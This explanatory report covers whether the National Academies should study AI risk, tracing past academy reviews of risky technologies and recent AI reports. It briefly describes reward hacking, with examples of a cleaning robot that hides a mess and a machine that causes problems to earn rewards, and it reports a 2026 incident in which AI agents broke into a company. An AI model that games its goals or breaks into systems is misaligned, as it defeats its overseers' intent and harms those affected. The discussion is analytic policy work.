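# Official expert reviews of AI risk and the case for a national academy study

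## What a national academy study is and how the idea reached AI

When experts disagree about a technology, governments often ask a body outside the civil service to weigh the evidence and advise them. In the United States, the government usually asks the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (the National Academies, or the Academies), private societies of elected members that advise it under a charter from Congress. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an obvious subject for such a review because researchers and officials disagree about how dangerous it is and how soon the worst dangers could arrive, and governments have to decide whether to make rules before those disagreements are settled.

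Congress chartered the oldest of the societies, the National Academy of Sciences, in March 1863. The charter requires the Academy to investigate and report on any scientific subject when a government department asks. The government covers the expenses, and the Academy takes no fee. The National Academy of Engineering followed in 1964 and the National Academy of Medicine, originally called the Institute of Medicine, in 1970. Congress gives the Academies no annual sum for advice, so each study needs an agency, legislature or foundation to request it and pay for it. Questions without a sponsor mostly go unanswered, even when many scientists think they are important.

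Congress took the ordinary route, for example, in a defence act that became law on 1 January 2021. In Section 5105 it directed the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, to contract with the Academies for a study of AI's current and future effects on the American workforce. According to *CIV*, a forum post summarising the provision, Congress wanted findings and recommendations within two years of the act's approval.

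### What the Academies produce

Of the three main products a sponsor can order, only the consensus study carries recommendations in the Academies' name.

- **Consensus study.** The Academies appoint a committee of unpaid experts and give it a statement of task, a written question that the committee must answer and may not go beyond. The members gather evidence, agree on findings and recommendations, and revise the draft in answer to outside reviewers before it appears.
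- **Rapid expert consultation.** A few experts write a short paper on an urgent question. The Academies review it before release, but the views in it are the authors' own, and under the Academies' standard terms it contains no policy recommendations.
- **Workshop proceedings.** A workshop, in the definition on the National Academies' *Workshops* page, is a "structured, public-facing event or series of events" on topics of mutual interest. The proceedings are a record of who said what. A speaker may recommend something there, but the Academies do not endorse it.

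Advice and recommendations are harder to tell apart in practice than their formal definitions suggest. When the National Academies announced a rapid expert consultation on AI and cyberattacks in June 2026, they said that the baseline level of cybersecurity across society must rise, through measures including better software and faster response to threats. A minister or a chief executive would read that as a recommendation. But a rapid expert consultation doesn't have a full committee's agreement behind its advice, and this matters most where experts disagree.

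A topic can also start inside the institution. The National Academies' Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Emerging Impacts follows technical advances and AI policy, with attention to national competitiveness and national security. Its members can identify topics for workshops, rapid expert consultations or consensus studies. They could therefore propose a study of AI risk without a request from Congress, though the study would still need funding.

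### Near-term and long-term risks

Near-term risks are harms that present AI systems already cause or could cause soon, such as fraud, cyberattack or job loss. Long-term risks are harms that people expect from more capable future systems, above all loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. People disagree about how far off such harms are. Public worry about long-term risks goes back at least to 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and several AI researchers voiced concern, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recounts. It grew in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to pause their biggest experiments. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from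 AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

One reason to put both kinds of risk in one study is that the technical problems overlap. In 2016 the White House asked the public for views on AI, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* collects excerpts from 14 of the responses. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the long-term safety of AI.) Two of the respondents described the same fault, reward hacking, in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats the purpose. Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, gave the example of a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote about much more capable systems and gave the example of a machine that causes problems in order to earn the reward for solving them. A committee that studied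 reward hacking in cleaning robots would therefore have done part of the work needed to understand it in more capable systems.

The Future of Life Institute noticed the same overlap at that year's White House workshops. Many speakers, especially at the first workshop, wanted to prioritize short-term concerns over artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks). Yet some of the issues they raised would also arise with AGI.

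Another reason is that topics get left out when nobody asks for them. The Office of Rep. Brad Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* statement, which announced a bill on catastrophic AI risk, charges that companies' research on preventing harm deals with short-term and fairly moderate matters such as privacy, and that virtually nobody works on catastrophic dangers. Sherman was arguing for his own bill, and the charge is surely too sweeping, since MIRI and others have worked on those dangers for years. But a committee must keep to its statement of task. If the sponsor includes only near-term harms, the members cannot take up loss of control even if they come to think it the larger problem.

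The practical argument against a joint study is that debate over long-term harms could delay useful findings on near-term ones. Near-term harms leave records that a committee can count, while the evidence on long-term harms consists largely of arguments, forecasts and a few early incidents. Members who would quickly agree about fraud could spend months debating superintelligence.

### From a scientific society to the White House

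AI researchers first organised a review of their field's long-term risks in 2008–09. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, brought together AI researchers from several institutions with scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law. They worked in subgroups on near-term developments, long-term possibilities, and legal and ethical concerns, then met at Asilomar in California. Most participants doubted that machines would improve themselves into an "intelligence explosion" or that there would be a large-scale loss of control. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

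Horvitz made the exercise permanent. In 2014, he and his wife endowed Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which convenes a new panel every few years to assess the state of the field and its effects on people and society. The first panel reported in September 2016 and saw no imminent threat to humankind. Both efforts drew on serious experts, but neither was an official review, because no government had asked for them and no agency had to respond to the findings.

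The official inquiry began that same year, under President Obama. In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, announced a series of public workshops and an interagency working group on the benefits and risks of AI. In June it invited public comments through its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which allowed respondents 2,000 words each. Safety and control was one of the topics, along with law, jobs, research gaps, training and the use of AI for the public good. By September OSTP had received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and industry (White House, 2016).

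The number of responses slightly overstates how much the request gathered. In the published collection, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), one man has three consecutive entries, and a student's answer and a San Diego company's answer each appear twice, word for word. Some entries are jokes, including one that reads, in full, "Use Clarke's three laws!" A truck driver warned that AI research would automate his job.

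Among the other respondents, researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory described using mathematical proof to check a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Their method found dangerous situations that ordinary simulation would have missed. A colleague argued that failures of practical AI would stay "limited, controllable, and repairable", because engineers decide how far each system's reasoning can reach. John Watson of Columbus Research, the San Diego company, was less confident. He worried that even a well-meaning researcher could let loose a rogue program on rented cloud computers, and he proposed, among other remedies, registering certain classes of AI developer so that the government could oversee them.

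The respondents disagreed about superintelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, thought it was decades away and possibly unattainable. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, asked officials to avoid alarming language about AI while the risk was speculative. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that a system might pursue its programmed goals too well, and that those might not be the goals people had intended. He said this concern had little to do with machines waking up and rebelling.

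They disagreed less about what to do. In 2016 Stephen Smith, responding for the AAAI, a scientific society, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligent AI. He also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and suggested that the government consider settings in which to limit the speed and scale of automated decisions. Soares, whose organisation was among the most worried about AI, took the long-term danger far more seriously but was less open to limits. He advised against broad regulation and wanted technical research instead.

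The administration published its conclusions in October 2016 in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. OSTP said the report drew on five public workshops and the 161 responses. The Committee on Technology of the National Science and Technology Council, a body of federal officials, judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy", as quoted by MIRI.

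One reason the officials gave was the wide gap they saw between the narrow AI of the day, built for particular tasks, and general AI. They noted that decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems had made little headway. They also agreed with what they took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive for at least decades. Whether or not the fears were justified, they held, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term. They thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on longer-term capabilities. They allowed that prudence called for some attention to harmful superintelligence, but said it should not be the main driver of policy.

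This was a defensible reading of the technology in 2016, and MIRI itself called the recommendations on general AI reasonable. The weak point is the claim that policy would be the same whether or not the fears were sound. That is true of measures such as better computer security, which are useful under any forecast, but not of measures that make sense mainly if the fears are sound, such as limits on how far a developer may let its systems run without human supervision. This flaw matters less the further off general AI seems, so the whole judgement depended on the forecast. The officials had mixed evidence on that. They cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, which was then 24 years away. They also thought it useful to repeat such surveys often enough to notice if researchers changed their minds, and they recorded what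 researchers would count as signs of general AI approaching, including success at broader and less structured tasks.

The OSTP report noted that many people compare the promise of AI to the advance of mobile computing. That November, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin responded in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016). He thought the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons, and suspected that OSTP had chosen a milder one to avoid alarming the public.

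In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. By September, a United Nations scientific panel of 40 experts was treating the break-in as evidence that people had failed to keep such systems under control, though it did not predict loss of control on a large scale, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *لجنة علمية عالمية تؤكد أخطار الذكاء الاصطناعي*. White House officials advised in 2016 against letting such fears drive policy, but the White House has since set up a task force on AI risk and given its head 120 days to recommend how the federal government should oversee the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*.

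### Who has asked for an academy study

In the 2016 inquiry, OSTP collected opinions, and federal officials then decided what to make of them. The inquiry did not require Koenig and Soares to meet and either sign a common text or set out exactly where they could not agree, whereas a consensus study would have.

None of the 161 respondents is known to have asked for a National Academies study. In its response, one of the longest on long-term risk, the Future of Life Institute asked for at least 5 percent of AI funding to go toward making systems robust, interpretable, safe and faithful to human values, but not for an academy study. None of the 14 excerpts that MIRI picked out for their bearing on safety contains such a request either, though there may be one in the rest of the collection. None has been found so far in later testimony or policy papers, and on present evidence the idea of an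 academy study of AI risk as a whole cannot be credited to anyone.

Several proposals come close to calling for a national academy study. *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks*, a policy paper from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes essentially the same work, a technical analysis of AI and a study of its current and emerging risks. It would assign this work to the Government Accountability Office, the audit and research agency that works for Congress. It argues in part that the 2021 closure of the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body Congress had set up, left lawmakers without a source of foresight.

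H.R. 6402, a bill in the Congress that began in January 2025, would have the National Academy of Sciences run a grant programme rather than a study of AI risk. According to Congress Docket's *To require the National Academy of Sciences to establish a grant program*, the Academy would draw up guiding principles with industry, government and universities, then award grants for safe AI models and research on them. Within a year of enactment, it would send a detailed proposal for the programme to the science committees of both chambers. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 summarises what appears to be the same bill and lists an evaluation of existing AI models and their safety protocols among the proposal's contents. That evaluation would cover some of the ground of a risk study, but a committee designing a grant programme has no reason to ask whether, say, the government should restrict the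 most capable models. The bill also assigns the work to the Academy's "Director", an office the Academy does not seem to have, since its head is a president.

Sherman's bill dates from the same period. His office consulted Soares while developing it. In 2016, Soares had told the White House that broad regulation was a mistake and that research was the better course.

Some of the groundwork for a study has taken place outside official channels. On 18 September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group founded by scientists from the atomic bomb project, held a forum in the US Capitol with the Future of Life Institute. According to the Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), policymakers and experts discussed which warning signs might mark a move toward more general and autonomous systems. They also looked for "no-regrets" actions against misuse,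 proliferation and loss of control. That search continued the 2016 argument about policies that hold good under either forecast, but the forum included loss of control from the start. A one-day forum can list such actions, but it cannot test each one against the evidence as a committee with a year and outside reviewers could.

### The Academies' own account

The National Academies say they are already working on AI. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026), which the Academies published on 24 September, begins with worries about the newest models and then lists the institution's work. In 2024 the National Academy of Sciences gathered experts on the responsible use of AI in research. The list continues with two consensus studies dated 2025, one on AI and the future of work and one on AI in the life sciences, and then the 2026 rapid expert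 consultation on cybersecurity. Congress ordered the study on work in the defence act, and it came out roughly two years after the deadline.

Every item on the list concerns one field. The same seems true of the Academies' wider output, judging by the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* page. It has more than thirty news items from 2022 to the spring of 2026, on subjects from cancer care and weather forecasting to the electricity grid. A few come close to the general question, including a feature on safer machine learning in high-stakes settings and an opinion piece on human control over systems that contain AI. The projects under way are also specialized. The National Academies plan a workshop and a consensus study on biological threats that someone might design with AI tools. They also plan an issue paper, *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, on the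 security weaknesses of AI systems.

Dividing the subject by field lets a committee of biologists say something definite about biology, but loss of control doesn't belong to any one field. It could come up in cybersecurity, biology or the electricity grid, and a committee whose statement of task covers one of these has no mandate to ask whether people can keep control of advanced AI in general.

Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, told Kearney that the Academies are "continually seeking opportunities" to explore how people can pursue AI safely. No announcement of a study of AI risk as a whole had been found by 26 October 2026. The White House had meanwhile turned to another body, the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, whose members the president appoints. At its first meeting that month, the new task force decided to commission a report on cybersecurity,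 biosecurity, "model control and accountability" and other concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

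## What academy studies of earlier risky technologies achieved

The Academies studied other technologies that frightened people long before AI, and five of those episodes are documented well enough to compare. In one, researchers stopped their own experiments within months. In another, the Academies' experts were right about the science, but governments took more than a decade to agree on even a weak treaty.

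### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another, and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. The usual host was *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg was preparing recombinant DNA that contained genes from a tumour virus when a colleague warned him that the genes might get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers. Berg put the work on hold because he could not rule out this risk, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

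Scientists at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards of recombinant DNA. Its president asked Berg for help, and Berg gathered a small group in April 1974. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July. Eleven people signed it, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose own experiments had helped to prompt the concern.

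The signatories asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile work.

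Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine all of them observed the pause, the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, where Eric Horvitz's AI panel would meet a generation later. They concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules. The NIH issued those rules in July 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on exit, and a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

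Congress considered several bills and passed none. Legislation was hardly needed, because the NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. The guidelines included a procedure for amending them, and within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal. The delay was short and nobody had this evidence in 1974, even if a sceptic could now call the pause unnecessary.

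### Carbon dioxide and climate

In 1979 President Carter wanted to make liquid fuel from American coal and shale, and some scientists feared this would add greatly to the carbon dioxide in the air. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, trace the study that followed to Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had read a newspaper article on the danger and asked the Academy for guidance. The study's published report attributes the request to the White House science office.

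Nine scientists under Jule Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) met at Woods Hole from 23 to 27 July 1979 and consulted one another over the following weeks. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues narrowed a broad subject to how well anyone could predict the effect on climate if carbon dioxide were certain to rise on a known schedule. They left future energy use to others because they did not think themselves competent to judge it.

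The group estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would add about 4 watts of heating per square metre, a figure they trusted to within 25 percent. Warmer air also holds more moisture, which traps still more heat. The group looked for anything that might cancel the warming, such as an increase in low cloud, and found nothing strong enough. The more realistic computer models gave a warming of 2 to 3.5°C. The group's own estimate was near 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. They added that the oceans could absorb enough heat to keep the warming from being noticed for decades, by which time a sizeable change might be inevitable.

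A later review, also called *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, concluded that many of the original findings were still valid after 30 more years of research.

Policy moved much more slowly. Charney's group recommended no policies, although Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board, warned in the foreword that a wait-and-see policy "may mean waiting until it is too late". Nierenberg and colleagues found minutes from that October in which members of Suomi's board complained of "hurried and irregular procedures" and objected that readers were treating the report as the board's official position.

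In June 1980 Congress created a corporation to encourage the production of 2 million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992. In the same act it ordered the Academy to study what burning such fuels would do to the climate. The White House did not approve the full funding until a year later. The resulting report, *Changing Climate*, came out in 1983 and recommended no immediate change to energy policy.

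Historians disagree about why. Oreskes, Conway and Shindell argued in 2008 that the committee's chairman, William Nierenberg, had played down the worries of its physical scientists. Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues reply, citing the committee's minutes and letters, that the conclusions were the members' shared view. He works at the Nierenberg Foundation, so he is not a neutral judge, but the paper shows that caution was common at the time. In the spring of 1980 another Academy panel, led by the economist Thomas Schelling, wrote of carbon dioxide, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." Governments agreed on the first climate treaty in 1992, 13 years after the Charney report, and it set no binding limits on their emissions.

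### Encryption

The cryptography study arose from a dispute between the government and the computer industry. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while federal agencies held copies of the keys. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, police could obtain the keys with a court order. Export rules meanwhile treated strong encryption as a munition. Because companies disliked making two versions of a product, they often sold the weak exportable one at home as well.

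The National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* in 1996. Congress had asked for the study in a defence act signed on 30 November 1993, but the Defense Department did not sign the contract until ten months later, on 30 September 1994. The committee finished 18 months after its first meeting, faster than the law required.

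The 16 members included a retired official of the National Security Agency, a former attorney general and Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. Their chairman wondered at first whether they would be able to talk to one another. Congress had told the defence agencies to cooperate fully, and 13 members had clearances to hear secret briefings. According to the National Research Council, all 13 agreed that the secret details mattered in particular cases but not to the general direction of policy. Officials could therefore no longer tell critics that seeing the secret information would change their minds.

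The committee recommended that no law bar any form of encryption inside the United States. It wanted export controls "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". It said products using the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard should be easy to export, and stronger ones should go quickly to approved foreign companies that agreed to give access to decrypted data when lawfully asked. It also advised the government to try key escrow for its own communications rather than push it on everyone else.

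Each bit added to a key doubles the work of guessing it, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 times harder to break than the 40-bit keys that companies could then export with little trouble. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) notes that in 1992 a personal computer could crack a 40-bit message in a month or so.

The government did most of what the committee advised and then went further. In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions rules to Commerce Department control. In 1998 his administration generally relaxed controls on 56-bit products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Rules issued in January 2000 let companies export encryption of any key length to most users after a technical review. The service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) reports that the new policy seemed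 to satisfy industry, while privacy groups still worried about surveillance.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the committee. Diffie and Landau describe the 2000 rules as the product of a "protracted tug of war" between the computer industry and the government. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people from the period for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. They conclude that key escrow ended chiefly because industry argued that it would cut off the global growth of American technology companies. The government also faced pressure from the courts. In April 1996, a month before the report appeared, a federal judge found that the source code of an encryption program was speech under the First Amendment. The committee gave officials a respectable way to back down, but they would probably have had to do so anyway.

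### Misuse of biotechnology

The anthrax letters of 2001 made Americans worry about what a terrorist could do with modern biology. Earlier that year, Australian researchers had reported that adding one gene to the mousepox virus let it kill even vaccinated mice. Two private sponsors, the Sloan Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, paid for an academy study of how to keep such research from being misused. Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, chaired the committee, which began work in 2002 and released its findings in October 2003. Its book, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is dated 2004.

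Fink's committee built on the recombinant DNA system. Universities already had local committees that checked experiments against the NIH guidelines, and Fink's committee wanted them to also review seven classes of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread. It proposed a national board of scientists and security experts to advise the government and the local committees.

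The government announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in March 2004, within six months, but the board did not meet until the middle of 2005. No federal policy required the review of experiments until March 2012, and that policy covered only a short list of pathogens in government-funded research.

By then the board had faced its hardest case, in which two laboratories had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. In late 2011 the board asked journals to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The following March it reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its recommendation, and both papers appeared that year. The board could only advise, and it considered the question after the scientists had finished the experiments.

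### Genome editing

In the 2010s a method called CRISPR made it cheap to change a gene at a chosen spot. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on. The Academies took up the issue on their own initiative, with money from several agencies and foundations, and in December 2015 held an international summit with the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

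A little over a year later, in February 2017, a committee of the Academies issued a more permissive report. The committee thought regulators might allow trials after much more research, but only to prevent a serious disease, where no reasonable alternative existed, and under strict oversight.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had ignored nearly every condition on the list. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors could already safely prevent a father from passing on the virus. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In 2020 a commission set up by the American academies and the Royal Society advised against attempting such a pregnancy until researchers could reliably make precise changes without causing unwanted ones.

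It would be unfair to blame the 2017 committee for what He Jiankui did. But a list of conditions is easier to misuse than a plain "not yet", because a scientist who wants to be first can persuade himself that he meets them.

### Why some advice took hold

The five cases differ in who controlled the work, who had to act, and how much it would cost them.

| Case | Did the advisers control the work? | Who had to act | Cost of following the advice |
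|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Largely: several of them did the experiments | Laboratories, then the NIH | A short delay to research |
| Carbon dioxide | No | Nobody in particular; in effect, every government | Very high, if governments acted on the estimate |
| Encryption | No | The president and Congress | Some access for police and spies; a gain for industry |
| Misuse of biotechnology | Partly: many were biologists | The federal health department | Low for the board, higher for the reviews |
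| Genome editing | Only in their own laboratories | Regulators and scientists in every country | Low for nearly everyone |

The cost of acting on the advice seems to best explain what each study achieved. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet, so the pause took no product off the market and cost no company revenue. After the Fink study, the government quickly set up a board that cost little, but took eight years to adopt reviews that would burden laboratories. The encryption committee gave advice that a powerful industry already wanted. Charney's group quantified a problem whose remedy would affect every power station and car, and its estimate alone changed very little.

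It also helps to address recommendations to a specific person. The Berg group told the director of the NIH, who controlled the funding, what his new committee should do. Charney's group had no equivalent official to address.

Genome editing shows that advice to hold back can fail even when most scientists agree with it and almost nobody loses anything by following it. One man with modest equipment broke the norm. When one person can do the harm, near-universal compliance is not enough, and somebody needs the power to stop that person.

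### What carries over to AI

For their meetings on AI in research in late 2023 and early 2024, the Academies commissioned background papers on how scientists had handled earlier breakthroughs. David Baltimore, who signed the 1974 letter, spoke to the participants about genome editing. *Overview and Context*, by Jamieson, Mazza and Kearney, describes how scientists have developed a range of ways to keep new research within their norms. The participants later urged scientists to stay "steadfast" in honouring those norms, but that appeal is aimed at people who use AI in research and has much less influence on the companies that build the models.

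The recombinant DNA precedent is weaker than it looks, mainly because private companies do most of the work on frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time). The scientists who called for a pause in Berg's 1974 letter were asking for a halt to their own experiments, and the NIH could cut off the funds of anyone who refused. Most signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause did not run the experiments it covered, and the leading laboratories carried on. A company that stops alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so no research agency can stop them by withholding a grant. An academy committee on AI would therefore have to address Congress or a regulator, as the cryptography committee did.

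Some lessons from these earlier studies apply to AI. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a committee would know whom to address. A lone scientist like He Jiankui could not train one, but could misuse a model that someone else had released, which is closer to the problem Fink's committee faced. The 1976 guidelines show how to regulate a technology whose risks are not yet understood, by starting with strict containment, tying it to the type of experiment, and loosening it as results come in. This approach would suit AI dangers that developers can test for, such as a model's skill at breaking into computers. It works less well for loss of control, because safe results from weaker systems may be weak evidence about a stronger one.

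Charney's method may be the most useful thing to copy. His group answered one question with a number and an error range, and stated what they had left out. But they had physical laws and several independent models to work from. Nobody has an equation for loss of control that experts trust to within 25 percent, so a committee that gave a single figure would be reporting its members' opinions.

Historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser studied the same past for the Academies, comparing early nuclear weapons work, the biotechnology of the 1970s and forensic science in the courts. They put less weight on scientists policing themselves and argue, as quoted by Jamieson and colleagues, that AI "needs ongoing and meaningful democratic oversight". The encryption and genome editing cases support their argument. Elected officials and courts settled the encryption case, and a criminal court enforced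 limits on genome editing that an academy report could not.

### How often governments follow academy advice

All five cases are famous, which makes them a biased sample. People remember the Berg letter because the pause held, and the Charney report because its estimate was right. Schelling's 1980 panel, which was just as distinguished but much too relaxed about the risk, is largely forgotten. Most academy reports attract little attention outside their fields, and historians rarely write about recommendations that agencies ignored.

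A fair estimate would need a count across all reports, or a random sample of them, and no such count has turned up. The closest evidence is a study of readers from 2022, in which Diana Hicks and colleagues used a language model to sort 1.6 million comments that Americans had left when they downloaded academy reports, explaining why they wanted them. About half the comments gave academic purposes, and the rest included some from people who wanted to do their jobs better or help a relative. The Academies evidently have many readers, but the comments don't show whether any agency changed a rule.

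Counting how often academy advice was followed would be difficult even with funding. The encryption study would score as a success because the government adopted most of its advice within four years, but industry and the courts might have led to the same changes without it. Fink's committee would score well on its proposed board and poorly on its proposed reviews. The Charney report would be left out because it contained no policy recommendations.

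## What National Academies reports on AI have recommended

Since November 2024, the Academies have released four reports that bear on the dangers of AI. Three are consensus studies, on jobs, biology, and machines whose failure can injure people, and the fourth is the rapid expert consultation on cybersecurity. Most of their advice is to measure, fund research, and prepare. None recommends a pause like the one Berg's group asked for in 1974.

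### Jobs and wages

On 21 November 2024, the National Academies released *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), the study that Congress had ordered in the 2021 defence act. The National Science Foundation paid for it, according to Blatt's *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (2024). Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee. The committee had to update a 2017 Academies study of information technology and the workforce, and to work out where AI would replace workers and where it would help them.

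Several of the committee's 11 findings concern how hard it is to predict progress in AI. The members agreed that significant further advances were highly likely, but reported that experts disagree about what those advances will be and when they will come. The committee therefore wanted policies that would work for many different technologies and timetables. White House officials had taken a similar position in 2016. But the committee also asked for scenario planning that included "radical improvements" in AI, which the officials had thought too remote to drive policy.

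On jobs, the members thought the important question was which kinds of expertise AI would make less valuable and which more. They sketched three futures. AI could take over more of the work of middle-skilled people and raise demand for elite experts. It could outcompete people at nearly everything, so that human labour lost much of its value. Or, more speculatively, it could help people without elite training do new kinds of expert work, which would make common skills valuable again.

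They judged the second future unlikely in the near term because AI had limitations, labour force growth was slowing, and new kinds of work might appear. They cited an estimate that more than 60 percent of current employment is in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

The first of those reasons has weakened fastest. In 2024 the committee described chatbots that could converse, summarise documents and write computer programs, but also made up facts and reasoned badly. By June 2026 an Academies publication on cybersecurity described agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps, operate other software and adapt as conditions change. The argument about new kinds of work is weaker too, since new work protects wages only if AI can't do it as well.

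The committee found that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity was still minimal, but thought significant effects were likely within a decade. It cited some estimates that annual growth in national output would rise from about 1.4 percent to 3 percent. It warned that wages might not keep up, because earlier technologies had raised output faster than pay.

The committee mainly asked for near-real-time measurement of how fast AI is improving, which firms are adopting it, and what happens to the workers. The Census Bureau already asks firms about their use of AI and can link the answers to records of their employees. Private companies have fresher data. LinkedIn has résumés, the payroll company ADP has salaries, and the job site Indeed has vacancies, but such companies are reluctant to share details because of competition and privacy. The committee suggested a law to let statistical agencies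 share business data more widely, and methods of computing on pooled data without exposing anyone's records. Blatt notes that the committee also raised the idea of an independent, government-chartered non-profit to organise the sharing.

The committee called its proposals "opportunities" rather than recommendations. Its summary lists 28, and 17 begin with the word "Support". The committee addressed the list as a whole to industry, non-profits, worker organisations, universities, civil society and government. It said who should act on only a few of the items, so an agency head would have to guess which of the others were meant for the agency.

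Two of the 28 deal directly with AI risk. One is support for basic research, including work on safety, on explaining how AI systems reach their outputs, and on alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend). The committee expected markets to underfund this research because most of the benefits go to people other than those who pay for it. The other is research on new harms that AI might cause by accident or through abuse. The committee also found that governments might need "new institutional forms" to keep up with the risks, but it did not design one.

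### Toxins and viruses

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called for a study of AI and biology, which the National Academy of Sciences and the Defense Department funded. In June 2024, officials from the Pentagon, the National Security Council and the White House science office told the study committee that they wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks. The National Academies published the study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, on 14 March 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order.

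The committee had to assess whether AI tools trained on biological data, such as DNA sequences and protein structures, could help someone design an infectious agent able to cause an epidemic or pandemic, and whether they could help prevent one. The members treated general chatbots as outside their scope, though they considered how people might later use one to operate biological tools. Unlike most of the encryption committee, they saw no classified information, so they assessed what the tools could do rather than who might want to misuse them.

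Biological engineers work in a cycle of designing something, building it, testing it, and learning from the result. The committee asked how much AI adds at each stage to what people could already do, and called this addition ΔAI. It found the largest gain in design. AI adds much less to building and testing, because someone still has to make the organism or molecule in a laboratory and find out whether it works. The committee then applied this analysis to three tasks of increasing difficulty.

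| Task | Could AI tools do it in early 2025? | What limited the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Design a toxin or another simple molecule | Yes | Harm would probably stay local |
| Make an existing pathogen more virulent | Only in part: tools might predict some specific features | Too little data, and too many interacting causes |
| Design a new virus from scratch | No | No suitable training data known to exist |

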